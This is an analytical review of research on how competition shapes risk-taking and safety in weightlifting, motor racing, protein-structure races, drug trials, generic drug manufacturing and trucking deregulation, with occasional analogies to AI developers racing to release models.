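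The result about copying is more useful for understanding AI developers than the one about position, though both are only associations. If developers behave like these players, one that visibly skips a safety test could make its rivals more willing to skip theirs, whatever their position in the race.

### Athletes who are just behind take the most risk

Weightlifting is a better test of position because athletes announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can observe how much risk an athlete chose separately from whether the lift succeeded. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compares the same athlete at different ranks within the same competition.

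Athletes took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth, announcing heavier weights, and then announced lighter ones as they fell further. Below 17th place, they took no more risk than the leader did. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

Prizes help to explain the pattern. The two largest jumps between neighbouring ranks came between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete just misses a medal. Further down, a heavier lift is unlikely to win anything. This fits the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that a competitor very far behind stops gambling. The results for sixth place may not apply to the sixth-best AI developer, because what matters is whether a valuable prize is within reach.

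The distance to the nearest rivals also mattered. Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes close behind the next competitor but well ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides. Athletes far behind the next competitor but only just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less than that same group, and seem to have been defending their place.

Leaders were also more likely to fail at a given weight. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to complete the lift than the same athlete in first, a difference Genakos and Pagliero suspect is due to psychological pressure. Failures alone would therefore have been a poor measure of risk-taking, because leaders chose lighter weights but were worse at lifting them.

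Biathlon is closer to a trade-off between speed and safety, because competitors ski hard and then have to shoot accurately, with a penalty for every miss. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) found in 130 World Cup races that skiing faster just before the last round of shooting led to more misses. Skiing one standard deviation faster, a typical amount of variation between skiers, raised the number of misses by about 6%. Athletes skied faster when more rivals were nearby and when the gaps to those rivals were smaller.

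In the study's mathematical model, competitors who are behind hurry more than they would without a contest, but this effect shrinks as the gap widens. Leaders may speed up or slow down. Gürtler and colleagues also review research on investment funds, where managers whose funds are doing badly tend to buy riskier assets. New money flows disproportionately to the best performers, so these managers have a lot to gain from a lucky bet.

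A threat from below can make the competitor in front take more risk. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied NASCAR races from 1990 to 2003 in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to take their place, and this threat from below mattered more than the chance to overtake someone above. Formula One has a similar pattern. In a 2018 study by Piezunka and colleagues, as summarised by the management scholar Henrich Greve, drivers of similar age collided especially often when they also had similar status, or when they ranked high and the season was nearly over.

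Nishihata and Otani (2024) found in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* that amateur bench pressers, who compete without prize money, also attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals ahead or behind. Those trying to overtake a stronger rival then failed more often, while those defending their rank were slightly more likely to succeed.

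These results conflict with the finding that weightlifters became cautious when only the rival below them was close. A plausible reason is that a weightlifter can often defend a place by completing a modest lift, while a racing driver has to keep going fast. An AI developer whose lead depends on releasing the next model first is more like the driver.

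## Protein structures and new drugs, where being first pays most

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, also race one another, but unlike weightlifters they usually can't see who is ahead. The team that publishes a new structure first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to measure how much quality scientists give up for speed. Few studies measure that trade-off so cleanly, because a public archive scores every finished structure with the same objective tests.

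Drug companies have far more money at stake. Studies of their clinical trials show how competition affects what companies disclose about their products, and whether developing drugs faster necessarily makes them more dangerous.

### Why a rival makes a scientist hurry

Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may both be working on the same protein. The project's potential, *P*, is what it would be worth if someone did it perfectly. After working for time *m*, a scientist achieves a share *Q(m)* of that potential. The first to finish receives a share *θ*₁ of the project's value as credit, and the second receives a smaller share, *θ*₂. If *π* is the probability of finishing first, each scientist chooses the *m* that maximises

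*P* × *Q(m)* × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂],

with a discount for credit that arrives later. Working longer raises *Q(m)* but lowers *π*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve months of work produces a structure worth 90 points out of 100, six months produces one worth 75, and finishing second halves the credit. A scientist with no rival should take twelve months. If a rival is certain to finish after nine months, taking twelve months earns only 45 points, while taking six still earns 75. Six months is the better choice once the chance of such a rival exceeds one in three. If second place earned 80% of the credit instead of half, the chance would have to exceed five in six.

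*P* multiplies the whole expression, so a more valuable project makes a scientist hurry only indirectly, by attracting rivals. Scientists put more resources into starting valuable projects, so each faces a higher chance of having a competitor and cuts the work short. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important proteins.

Neither scientist knows when the other started, so neither can act as a leader or a follower. The model therefore covers only preemption and leaves out gambling when behind.

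### How the archive measures speed and quality

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures there. Most structures come from X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. Better crystals and more patient fitting improve the model.

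Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into one index of quality:

- Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms the data show individual atoms, and above 4 the positions of single atoms mean nothing.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside for this test. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
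- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means that the model is wrong.

The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, and in 2014 it ran the same tests on all its older structures. Scientists therefore cannot make their own work look better than it is. The index also measures only how well a scientist did the job, not how interesting the protein is.

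Speed is harder to observe because the archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure, but not when it began growing crystals, which can take longer than everything else.

Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it in its first three years. They used only facts that a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already discuss it. The prediction accounts for about 18% of the variation in citations, so it is a rough guide to what scientists would have expected.

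### Important proteins, hasty work

The main comparison covers 16,215 proteins whose structures university and company scientists were the first to solve. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

About 6% of low-potential proteins were in a race, meaning a second team had already deposited its own version when the first team's structure became public. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins, an increase of more than 60%. Teams also finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is the difference between an average structure and one near the 25th percentile.

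Among structures by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality is still about 0.5 standard deviations, so any tendency of careless scientists to choose fashionable proteins explains only part of the gap. The difference in speed is no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

A more serious possibility is that important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins generally are, but controlling for size shrinks the estimated quality gap by only about a tenth. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups provide a stronger check, because they have much less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. Their mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should fall as steeply as other scientists'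 does when a protein has more potential.

It falls less than half as steeply. These are the differences between a high-potential and a low-potential protein, worked out from the published coefficients:

| | University and company scientists | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

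The last column gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of competition. It probably understates the effect on quality, because the genomics groups publish some of their work and may also feel some pressure. The two groups' work is about equally good for low-potential proteins, so university scientists are not careless in general. The genomics groups also take about a year less on average, partly because they seldom write a paper, so a short project is not always a rushed one.

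One result fits this account less well. After allowing for size, structures that were in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that this measure is too noisy because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, and many who feared one had none. They instead used whether a protein came from a human, because possible medical uses attract more teams. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and that extra competition was associated with about two months' less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This evidence is persuasive only if human proteins have no other reason to be worse. Complexity doesn't seem to be one, since they were, if anything, slightly simpler than the others.

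### What scientists say they would do

A survey experiment avoids these problems by assigning the competition at random. Hill and Stein wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete answers. Some respondents imagined a project that another team was almost certainly working on, and others imagined one with almost no chance of a rival. Those who imagined a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others.

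Respondents also said which of six checks they would carry out before submitting a paper, such as repeating the main experiments or proofreading the manuscript. When a rival was likely, the average score for these checks fell by only 3.4%, though the scores for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones fell by 5% to 10%. Cutting a third of the time while dropping almost none of the checks sounds optimistic. Scientists may not like to admit to cutting corners, even in an anonymous survey.

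A wider version, with 8,237 respondents across several sciences, gave similar results. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and lowered the score for checks in 10 of 11 comparisons. Fewer than one in ten scientists replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

### Most of the lost quality came back, at a price

A rough model of a protein's structure may be enough to understand what the protein does, but a chemist designing a drug needs a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from university and company scientists did not reach that resolution.

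Hill and Stein found that other teams later recovered about 75% of the quality lost to racing, judging by the best structure anyone eventually deposited for each protein. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant starting again with new crystals. Suppose a scientist could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but rushes and reaches 3.0 in six months. A second scientist then needs a full year to reach 2.5, so the work takes eighteen months in total instead of twelve.

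Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which later versions were attempts to fix a poor earlier one. Even the lower figure could be too high if the first attempt made the second cheaper, or if new equipment would have led scientists to redo some structures anyway.

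Some mistakes in medicine are just as hard to repair. During AstraZeneca's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, some participants accidentally received half a dose. Hill and Stein think time pressure probably caused the error, and point out that correcting it properly would have required new volunteers and a new trial.

In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams would leave that protein alone. This custom gave the leading team a secure lead and time to do careful work. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result.

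This history supports the race models in which a wide, secure lead makes a team more cautious. But such a lead can be fragile, since this one lasted only while every other team agreed to respect it.

### Drug companies that hide results from their rivals

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it harmed patients' hearts. The drug had 80 million users and annual sales of $2.5 billion. Years earlier, trial results had shown Merck that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) recounts that Merck withheld the findings because it feared Vioxx would compare badly with Celebrex, Pfizer's competing drug.

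The case complicates the idea that a firm with more to lose will be more careful. Merck had an enormous business to protect, and concealment protected it for several years. A firm with high franchise value has reason to avoid visible disasters, but that can also lead it to hide a danger.

To find out whether competition generally makes companies more secretive, Kao studied trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of most such trials on a public registry, usually within a year of finishing. Only about 30% of the trials in the data had results there within two years. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not issue its first notice of non-compliance until 2021.

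Companies were less likely to report their results in diseases where more rivals were running trials. Diseases with more competition may also differ in other ways, so Kao looked for a sudden increase in competition that companies could not predict, such as the approval of a promising rival drug. The FDA's faster review for such drugs takes 226 days on average, but the time varies too much for competitors to anticipate the approval date.

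The study compared trials that companies started after a rival's approval with trials in diseases where no rival had yet won approval, allowing for lasting differences between diseases. A rival's approval lowered the share of trials with results on the registry within two years by 5.3 percentage points, or 13% of the average share of 41%. Before the approvals, reporting had not been falling faster in the affected diseases than in the others.

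Kao found little sign that companies reported less because competition had left them with worse drugs. A rival's approval did not significantly change the chance that a trial would lead to the next stage of development, and reporting fell by similar amounts for drugs that advanced and drugs that didn't. Companies have reasons to withhold good results as well as bad ones. Rivals can learn from published results which diseases are worth pursuing and which side effects to expect, and publication can weaken a company's later patent claims.

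Publicly funded research provides a comparison, as it did for proteins. Sponsors of publicly funded trials also reported less on diseases that many competitors were working on, but the link between competition and reporting less was stronger for private companies, which have more to gain from secrecy.

Trial design changed much less than reporting did. After a rival's approval, the share of trials that assigned patients to treatments at random fell by 1.5 percentage points from about 92%. Kao suggests that regulators' expectations limit how far companies can weaken a trial. The FDA examines a trial's design closely when it decides on a drug, but for years it hardly enforced the duty to publish. Competition seems to have had more effect where regulators checked less, which is a reason for caution about AI developers' system cards.

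These results concern how many competitors a company has more than its place among them. Kao split companies by research experience, which is at best a rough proxy for position. Reporting fell in both groups, although the result for less experienced companies' successful drugs was not statistically significant. Publicly traded companies appeared to react less than privately held ones, but that difference was not significant either.

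### When faster development did not cost safety

Haste lowered the quality of protein structures, but speed can also come from better organisation. In 2012 the US Congress created the "breakthrough therapy" designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and that early tests suggest are much better than existing treatments. A company whose drug receives the designation gets frequent advice from senior FDA staff on how to run the remaining trials, but the drug must still meet the same standard for approval.

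Chandra, Kao and colleagues found in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2026) that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting the safety of the drugs once they were on sale. The benefit was greatest for less experienced firms, perhaps because they had more to learn from the FDA's advice.

An earlier draft, which estimated the reduction at 24% for the last stage of trials, explains the method. Because the FDA chooses unusually promising drugs for breakthrough designation, comparing them directly with other drugs would be misleading. Chandra and colleagues started with 60 designated drugs and looked for similar drugs from before 2012 that would probably have qualified. They then compared the change in trial time between the earlier and later drugs in this group with the change among ordinary drugs over the same period. Designated drugs spent an average of 33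 months in the last stage, and the time saved was worth more than $5 million in trial costs per drug.

The evidence on safety is less conclusive than the evidence on speed. It consists of reports of side effects per patient in the first three and the first five months after approval. One of the draft's six estimates showed a significant change, a 146% increase in reports in the first three months, but the increase did not persist over five months. The study included 60 designated drugs and counted reports for at most five months, so it could easily miss a rare danger or one that takes a year to appear. The heart risks of Vioxx, for example, became public only after years of sales.

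The companies saved time by changing how they ran trials. Under the programme, last-stage trials were about 21 percentage points less likely to assign patients at random, and 56 points less likely to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving the new drug. Chandra and colleagues note that neither practice is inherently linked to a drug's safety, and that a control group can be unethical when doctors already know how a deadly disease progresses. But both practices make a trial's results more trustworthy, so the companies may have kept their drugs as safe as before while producing weaker evidence about how well those drugs worked.

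Older studies of fast approvals reached mixed conclusions. Most looked at how quickly the FDA reviews a finished application, whereas the breakthrough programme shortened the companies' own trials and had no detectable effect on review time. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mary Olson that linked shorter reviews to more reports of side effects. Daniel Carpenter and co-authors reported, also in 2008, that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than those approved at other times. Other researchers, including Philipson and co-authors in 2008 and Schick and co-authors in 2017, found no link between faster reviews and harm.

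Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count reports. A drug with 300 reports among 30,000 patients is no more dangerous than one with 100 reports among 10,000, but it looks three times worse in a study of totals. Drugs that the FDA hurries through are often in high demand. In the draft by Chandra and colleagues, total reports rose significantly for breakthrough drugs, but reports per patient mostly did not.

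The source of the time pressure may matter too. A deadline, like the fear of a rival, gives whoever is checking the product less time. The breakthrough programme instead added expert attention, which helped companies avoid unnecessary work. Fast development is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless we also know why it was fast.

### Going first can mean waiting longer

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of product has to wait while the regulator decides how to judge it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied this wait for medical devices in the United States. The first device of a kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the next one, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that moved early.

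Stern found that a device's novelty had little to do with the delay. Uncertainty about the FDA's procedure mattered more. In an earlier version of the research, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern reported that later devices were approved about 40% faster when it was clear what an application should contain. The first applicant had in effect borne the burden of working out those requirements for later ones.

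Stern estimates that the extra wait uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University. As a result, smaller companies are less likely to be pioneers.

Regulation of this kind reduces the usual advantage of being first. It forces the leader to wait, so the delay is not evidence that leaders are more careful. It also makes rushing less rewarding, since a company that gains six months in the laboratory may lose them in regulatory review. A close follower benefits from clearer rules and a shorter wait, and has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader.

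### What companies do when a rival fails

A rival's failed trial helps a drug company by removing a competitor, but it also suggests that the company's own drug may have the same problem. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, compared these two effects by following drug projects from 1997 to 2014. The study concentrated on phase II trials, usually the first big test of whether a drug works.

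The response depended on how much the two drugs had in common:

| The failed rival drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

The failure of a drug for the same disease encouraged companies to continue only where there were few competitors to begin with. Elsewhere, the warning about the technology outweighed the prospect of a larger market, which suggests that competition was not their main concern. Companies with projects in the final stage of trials reacted less to all such news, presumably because they already knew more about their own drug.

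A company may drop a project to save money rather than for safety, and many drugs fail because they don't work. Still, these companies were in an expensive race and gave up when they learned that a rival had run into problems. Krieger estimates that companies redirected more than $2 billion of research spending because of what they learned this way.

Krieger found signs that companies were more willing to start testing risky drugs when more rivals were working on the same technology, since each rival might reveal a problem early and save them the cost of finding it themselves. But companies rarely waited for others to go first, because patents and long development times reward an early start.

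A rival's success can also discourage a company. Kao, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found in *Competition and Innovation Revisited* that trials were less likely to lead to the next stage after a competitor's drug received the breakthrough designation. This resembles the discouragement effect, but Kao's own study found no such change after a rival's drug was approved, so the evidence is divided.

Learning from failure also requires someone to admit it, and competition makes companies less willing to. When Merck finally withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer halted its existing trials of Celebrex and began testing the drug's safety. Kao points out that Pfizer could have started those tests sooner, or avoided some of the work, if Merck had disclosed what it knew.

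## Generic drug factories, where price decides

Once a drug's patents expire, other companies can sell copies, called generics, and they compete on price instead of racing to invent the drug. Generics account for about 90% of US prescriptions. A generic maker can't pull ahead with a better drug, because its rivals sell the same one, so we can learn little from this market about how leaders and followers differ. It is a better test of franchise value, because fierce price competition leaves each company with little future profit to protect.

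### A fixed recipe and hidden workmanship

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can win approval for a generic by showing that it is equivalent to the original drug, without repeating the clinical trials. The company can't change what is in the drug, but it has a lot of freedom in running the factory. For example, the FDA's manufacturing rules require it to train its workers but let it decide how rigorously, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

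George Ball, a professor of operations management who used to run medical factories, told US senators that almost nobody in the supply chain can tell a well-made generic from a poor one. He argued that this makes cutting corners economically rational (Ball, 2025, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*).

Insurers add to the pressure by generally paying a pharmacy the same amount whichever version of a generic it buys, so the pharmacy earns most from the cheapest. Four buying groups account for more than 90% of generic purchases, and a month's supply of many top-selling generics costs a pharmacy less than $1.50, according to Marta Wosinska's *When cheap becomes fragile* (Brookings, 2026). Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, wrote in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3* that prices for older generics often fall below the full cost of making, checking and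 distributing them, which tempts makers to skimp on quality or stop production.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether competition lowers quality in such a market. If a regulator fixes the price, companies can compete only on quality, so competition improves it. If companies set their own prices, quality falls in some models and rises in others.

The Center for American Progress cites research in which more than 40% of generics had a single producer and the median number of producers was two. Intense competition is more common among drugs with large sales.

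### Serious recalls rise and minor ones fall

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examines 939 recalls at 64 companies from 2002 to 2014 to test the link between competition and quality. It measures competition with the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, which separates original drugs from generics. Competition increases as more generic versions of a drug are listed.

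Recalls for manufacturing faults became more common as competition increased. The increase was in Class 1 and Class 2 recalls, which cover faults that could kill or injure patients. Class 3 recalls, which cover minor problems such as small labelling errors, decreased.

Companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily, as Ball wrote in The Conversation, but managers have little choice when a fault could kill someone. They have a lot of discretion over minor faults, such as a smudged label. If competition leads a company to spend less on training and maintenance, minor faults should become more common along with serious ones. The fall in Class 3 recalls therefore suggests managers under pressure were leaving minor faults unreported.

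This is an inference, because the data record recalls, not the faults themselves. Companies with many rivals might really have made fewer labelling mistakes. But they have a strong motive to avoid recalls. *In Defense of the Middleman* (Ishitani, 2025) uses differences in the timing of FDA announcements from 2000 to 2022 to estimate how buyers respond. Wholesalers and pharmacies cut their purchases of a recalled drug by 60%, and the effect lasted for up to ten years. Their purchases hardly changed when a plant failed an inspection. A manager who chooses to announce a recall therefore risks losing more than half of the drug's sales.

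Under-reporting can make the total count of incidents fall even when faults are rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new competition raises a company's serious faults from 10 to 15 a year and its minor faults from 40 to 60. The company recalls every drug with a serious fault, but the share of minor faults that lead to a recall drops from 75% to 30%. Total recalls fall from 40 to 33, although total faults rise from 50 to 75.

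A count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way, because developers decide whether to disclose many of their smaller failures. A developer under pressure could report fewer of these failures while its models were getting worse, much as drug companies published fewer trial results after a rival's success.

### Warning letters and the cost of watching more closely

*Do Firms Skimp on Quality in Competitive Markets?*, a paper presented at a health economists' conference in June 2019, applies the idea of franchise value to drug factories. Its model predicts that companies with thin profit margins will be more willing to risk a penalty that would force them out of the market. The paper compares this prediction with FDA warning letters (formal notices of serious violations) from 1999 to 2017.

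Makers of generics received more warning letters than makers of brand-name drugs. The number of letters also jumped after the FDA began to monitor foreign plants more closely, a decision unrelated to any change in the plants. Inspectors were more likely to detect a violation at foreign makers of generics than at other makers.

The research appears to have remained a conference paper, and its abstract doesn't give the size of any of these effects. The jump in letters is also better evidence about detection than about quality, because closer monitoring probably uncovered violations that already existed. The FDA sent drug makers nearly five times as many warning letters in fiscal year 2018 as in 2015, and its *Safety, efficacy and quality remain top priorities* similarly attributes this later increase to better-targeted inspections rather than declining quality.

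Inspection results also depend on the inspector. Ball and two co-authors found in 2017 that the FDA's ratings of a plant predicted later recalls only if the inspector had never visited the plant before.

Besides having more rivals, generic makers change products more often than brand-name makers. According to Brookings, a brand-name production line may make one drug for several years, while a generic line may make 20 to 30 in a single year. At each switch, one drug can contaminate the next. Generic plants might therefore have more violations even if their managers were just as careful, although price competition is part of the reason they change products so often.

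The paper also found that fewer companies entered the market when monitoring increased, which is a drawback of stricter oversight. Having fewer entrants reduces pressure on prices, which may help quality, but it also leaves fewer alternative suppliers when a factory has to close.

### How unrewarded quality becomes a shortage

In 2011 the United States ran short of 251 medically necessary drugs. Almost three-quarters were sterile injectables, such as morphine, chemotherapy drugs and the anaesthetic propofol. Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosinska, both then at the FDA, argued in a 2013 paper that the shortages arose because buyers could not observe quality and so could not reward it. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages* explains their argument in detail.

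Hospitals treated all approved versions of a generic as equally good, so a company that improved its factory couldn't charge more. Hospitals rarely noticed differences in quality, because patients who receive injections are often already very ill, and doctors seldom suspect the drug when one develops an infection. Some factories had run continuously since the 1960s, and some production lines had received few upgrades. Eventually glass, metal, bacteria or mould turned up in the vials and production had to stop. Quality failures at factories directly caused 56% of the injectable shortages in 2011.

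A stoppage turned into a shortage because few other factories could take over. Seven companies made nearly all sterile injectables, often on lines that could make only certain drugs. When two companies stopped making propofol, for example, the only remaining maker could not keep up with demand. Many contracts penalised a maker for failing to deliver, but the penalties had little effect because the hospital often had no other supplier.

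The clearest sign that profit margins mattered is that brand-name drug makers arranged backup factories more often than generic makers did. Only 11 of 900 applications for generic injectables between 2000 and 2011 named a second factory that could make the finished drug, compared with almost 20% of those for brand-name injectables. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* (2013) reports Woodcock and Wosinska's explanation that brand-name makers invest more in quality and spare capacity because they earn more on each sale. Unlike warning letters, this evidence doesn't depend on how hard inspectors look. But a backup factory mainly protects supply, so it is only indirect evidence about the safety of each dose.

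Having few suppliers also weakens the regulator, because the FDA may tolerate violations at a factory if closing it would leave patients without a drug. Wosinska calls this the "too important to fail" problem and says it arises especially when the offending company has a large market share. Franchise value gives a dominant company more to lose from a forced closure, but dominance can also make closure less likely.

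*The FDA Updates Its View of Drug Shortages* (2013), a post on Adam Fein's trade blog Drug Channels, called the central claim about buyers "powerful, but unsupported" and doubted that hospitals still thought supplies were reliable after years of shortages. Ishitani's later evidence partly supports both sides. Buyers pay about 2% more for each 10% reduction in the probability of a future recall, but they largely ignore failed inspections, so they seem to care more about whether a drug will arrive than about how well the factory made it. Between 2000 and 2022, 57% of plants failed at least one inspection, counting the FDA's middle grade as a failure, and 28% received the worst grade.

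Woodcock and Wosinska also limited their argument to sterile injectables. Companies can increase production of tablets much more easily, so poor quality is less likely to cause tablet shortages.

### The same drug from different countries

If companies decide which recalls to announce, a better measure of quality has to come from outside the companies. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) used reports of serious adverse events, harms to patients such as hospitalisation, disability or death. The FDA doesn't publish which factory makes each drug, so they identified the factories from a database of drug labels.

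They then matched drugs that had the same active ingredient and form (such as a tablet) and were taken the same way. The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* reported that this gave them 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies. The drugs from emerging economies had 54% more unexpected serious adverse events. The comparison took account of the volume sold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events*.

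Generics that had been on the market for several years accounted for the entire difference. This fits the idea that manufacturers cut costs as prices fall. If the difference had come from something constant about Indian factories, it should have appeared in newer drugs too.

Recall figures alone would not have shown this gap. In fiscal year 2024, 48% of the sites responsible for recalls were in the United States and 41% were in India, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026), although India makes 61% of the generic tablets and capsules that US pharmacies sell and the United States makes 22%. The comparison is rough because the recall figures also cover other types of drug.

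Adverse event reports also have weaknesses, because doctors and patients report only some of the harm they see and cannot be sure that the drug caused it. Ball argues that such random errors would hide a difference between countries rather than create one. That is reasonable, but the errors may not be random. For example, if Indian drugs went more often to pharmacies with older or sicker patients, they would appear more dangerous than they are.

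Weaker oversight is another possible explanation. The FDA usually inspects US factories with little or no warning but has given Indian ones weeks or months to prepare. It recently tried unannounced inspections in India, and Ball and colleagues compared the results with earlier inspections of the same plants in a working paper. The odds of receiving the worst grade rose by nearly 250%, which would turn a 10% chance into about 28%. John Gray, one of the researchers, told the Kelley School of Business that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones, and that he sees the problem as one of regulatory oversight. The FDA announced more unannounced foreign inspections in May 2025. The industry supports expanding them where appropriate, though the Association for Accessible Medicines' *Quality Position Statement* (2026) maintains that announced inspections remain effective.

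Profit figures also show that thin margins don't fully explain poor quality. In *Re-Shoring of Generic Drug Global Supply Chain*, Lu and Shih (2026) studied 90 listed generic makers from 2017 to 2019 and found that those based in India and China had higher operating margins than those based in the United States and Europe. Yet Indian and Chinese plants receive the FDA's worst grade more often than US plants. A company's overall margin may, however, hide losses on its oldest drugs.

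Laboratory tests offer some reassurance. In *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* (2020), FDA researchers Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues tested 252 samples of tablets and capsules from 46 companies. Every sample contained the right amount of the drug and dissolved properly. Some generics from the United States were no more consistent than those from India, and in some cases they were slightly less consistent. Brand-name drugs dissolved more consistently than generics, which suggests a difference between types of maker even where there was none between countries. But the samples date from 2015 or earlier, and the tests did not look for contamination.

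Ball wants drug labels to show the country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars. In experiments with thousands of participants, he and his colleagues found that consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. Wosinska doubts that informing consumers would work, because patients don't choose which company's version the pharmacy stocks, and the buying groups that do choose have little financial reason to pay for quality.

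## Trucking companies after deregulation

The people a trucking company's drivers endanger are mostly in other vehicles, while its customers are the businesses whose freight it carries. Much of the harm is therefore an externality, unlike the harm from a badly made pill, which falls on the person who takes it.

Reputation is also a weak restraint. Moses and Savage (1988), summarizing a conference on trucks and airlines in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, pointed out that each fatal truck crash kills few people and gets almost no attention outside the local area. They proposed a file of every company's crashes that shippers could consult, partly because shippers might avoid companies that could bring them legal trouble.

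No company wins a trucking market by getting there first, so we can learn little about racing from the industry. But since 1980, new companies have constantly entered it, and many established ones have been short of money.

### How the industry opened up

From 1935, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) severely limited the number of companies that could carry freight between states, and those companies could legally agree on prices. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed almost all barriers to entry and gave companies much more freedom to set their own prices. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* cites figures showing that the number of truckers with ICC authority rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986.

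Competition reduced the established companies' profits. Moses and Savage report that expenses at the 20 largest rose from 94.0% of revenue in 1980 to 96.4% in 1985, lowering their operating profit from 6% of revenue to 3.6%. Truckers' wages fell 3% a year after inflation over the same period.

Many people expected safety to suffer. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, explains why three kinds of company might take too little care:

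- Inexperienced entrants know what training and equipment cost today, but may not realise how much crashes will cost them over the years.
- "Fly-by-night" companies charge the price of a careful service, provide a careless one, and leave the market before customers find out.
- Companies close to bankruptcy can save money on maintenance and training, and bankruptcy will protect them from claims if there is a major crash.

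Training should help companies that are merely inexperienced but won't help those that understand the risk and have little to lose, so how much training helps overall depends on which kind is more common.

### Do new companies crash more often?

The best-known evidence comes from Corsi and Fanara (1988), in *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve*. They used federal safety reviews from September 1986 to April 1988 and grouped companies by the date on which the ICC had first certified them:

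| | Before July 1980 | July 1980 to 1984 | 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Had an effective system to control drivers' hours | 37% | 35% | 17% |
| Followed vehicle inspection procedures | 41% | 47% | 29% |
| Had a driver safety training programme | 34% | 32% | 17% |

The newest companies crashed 47% more often per mile than the oldest. Corsi and Fanara concluded that companies become safer as they gain experience, and called this the safety learning curve.

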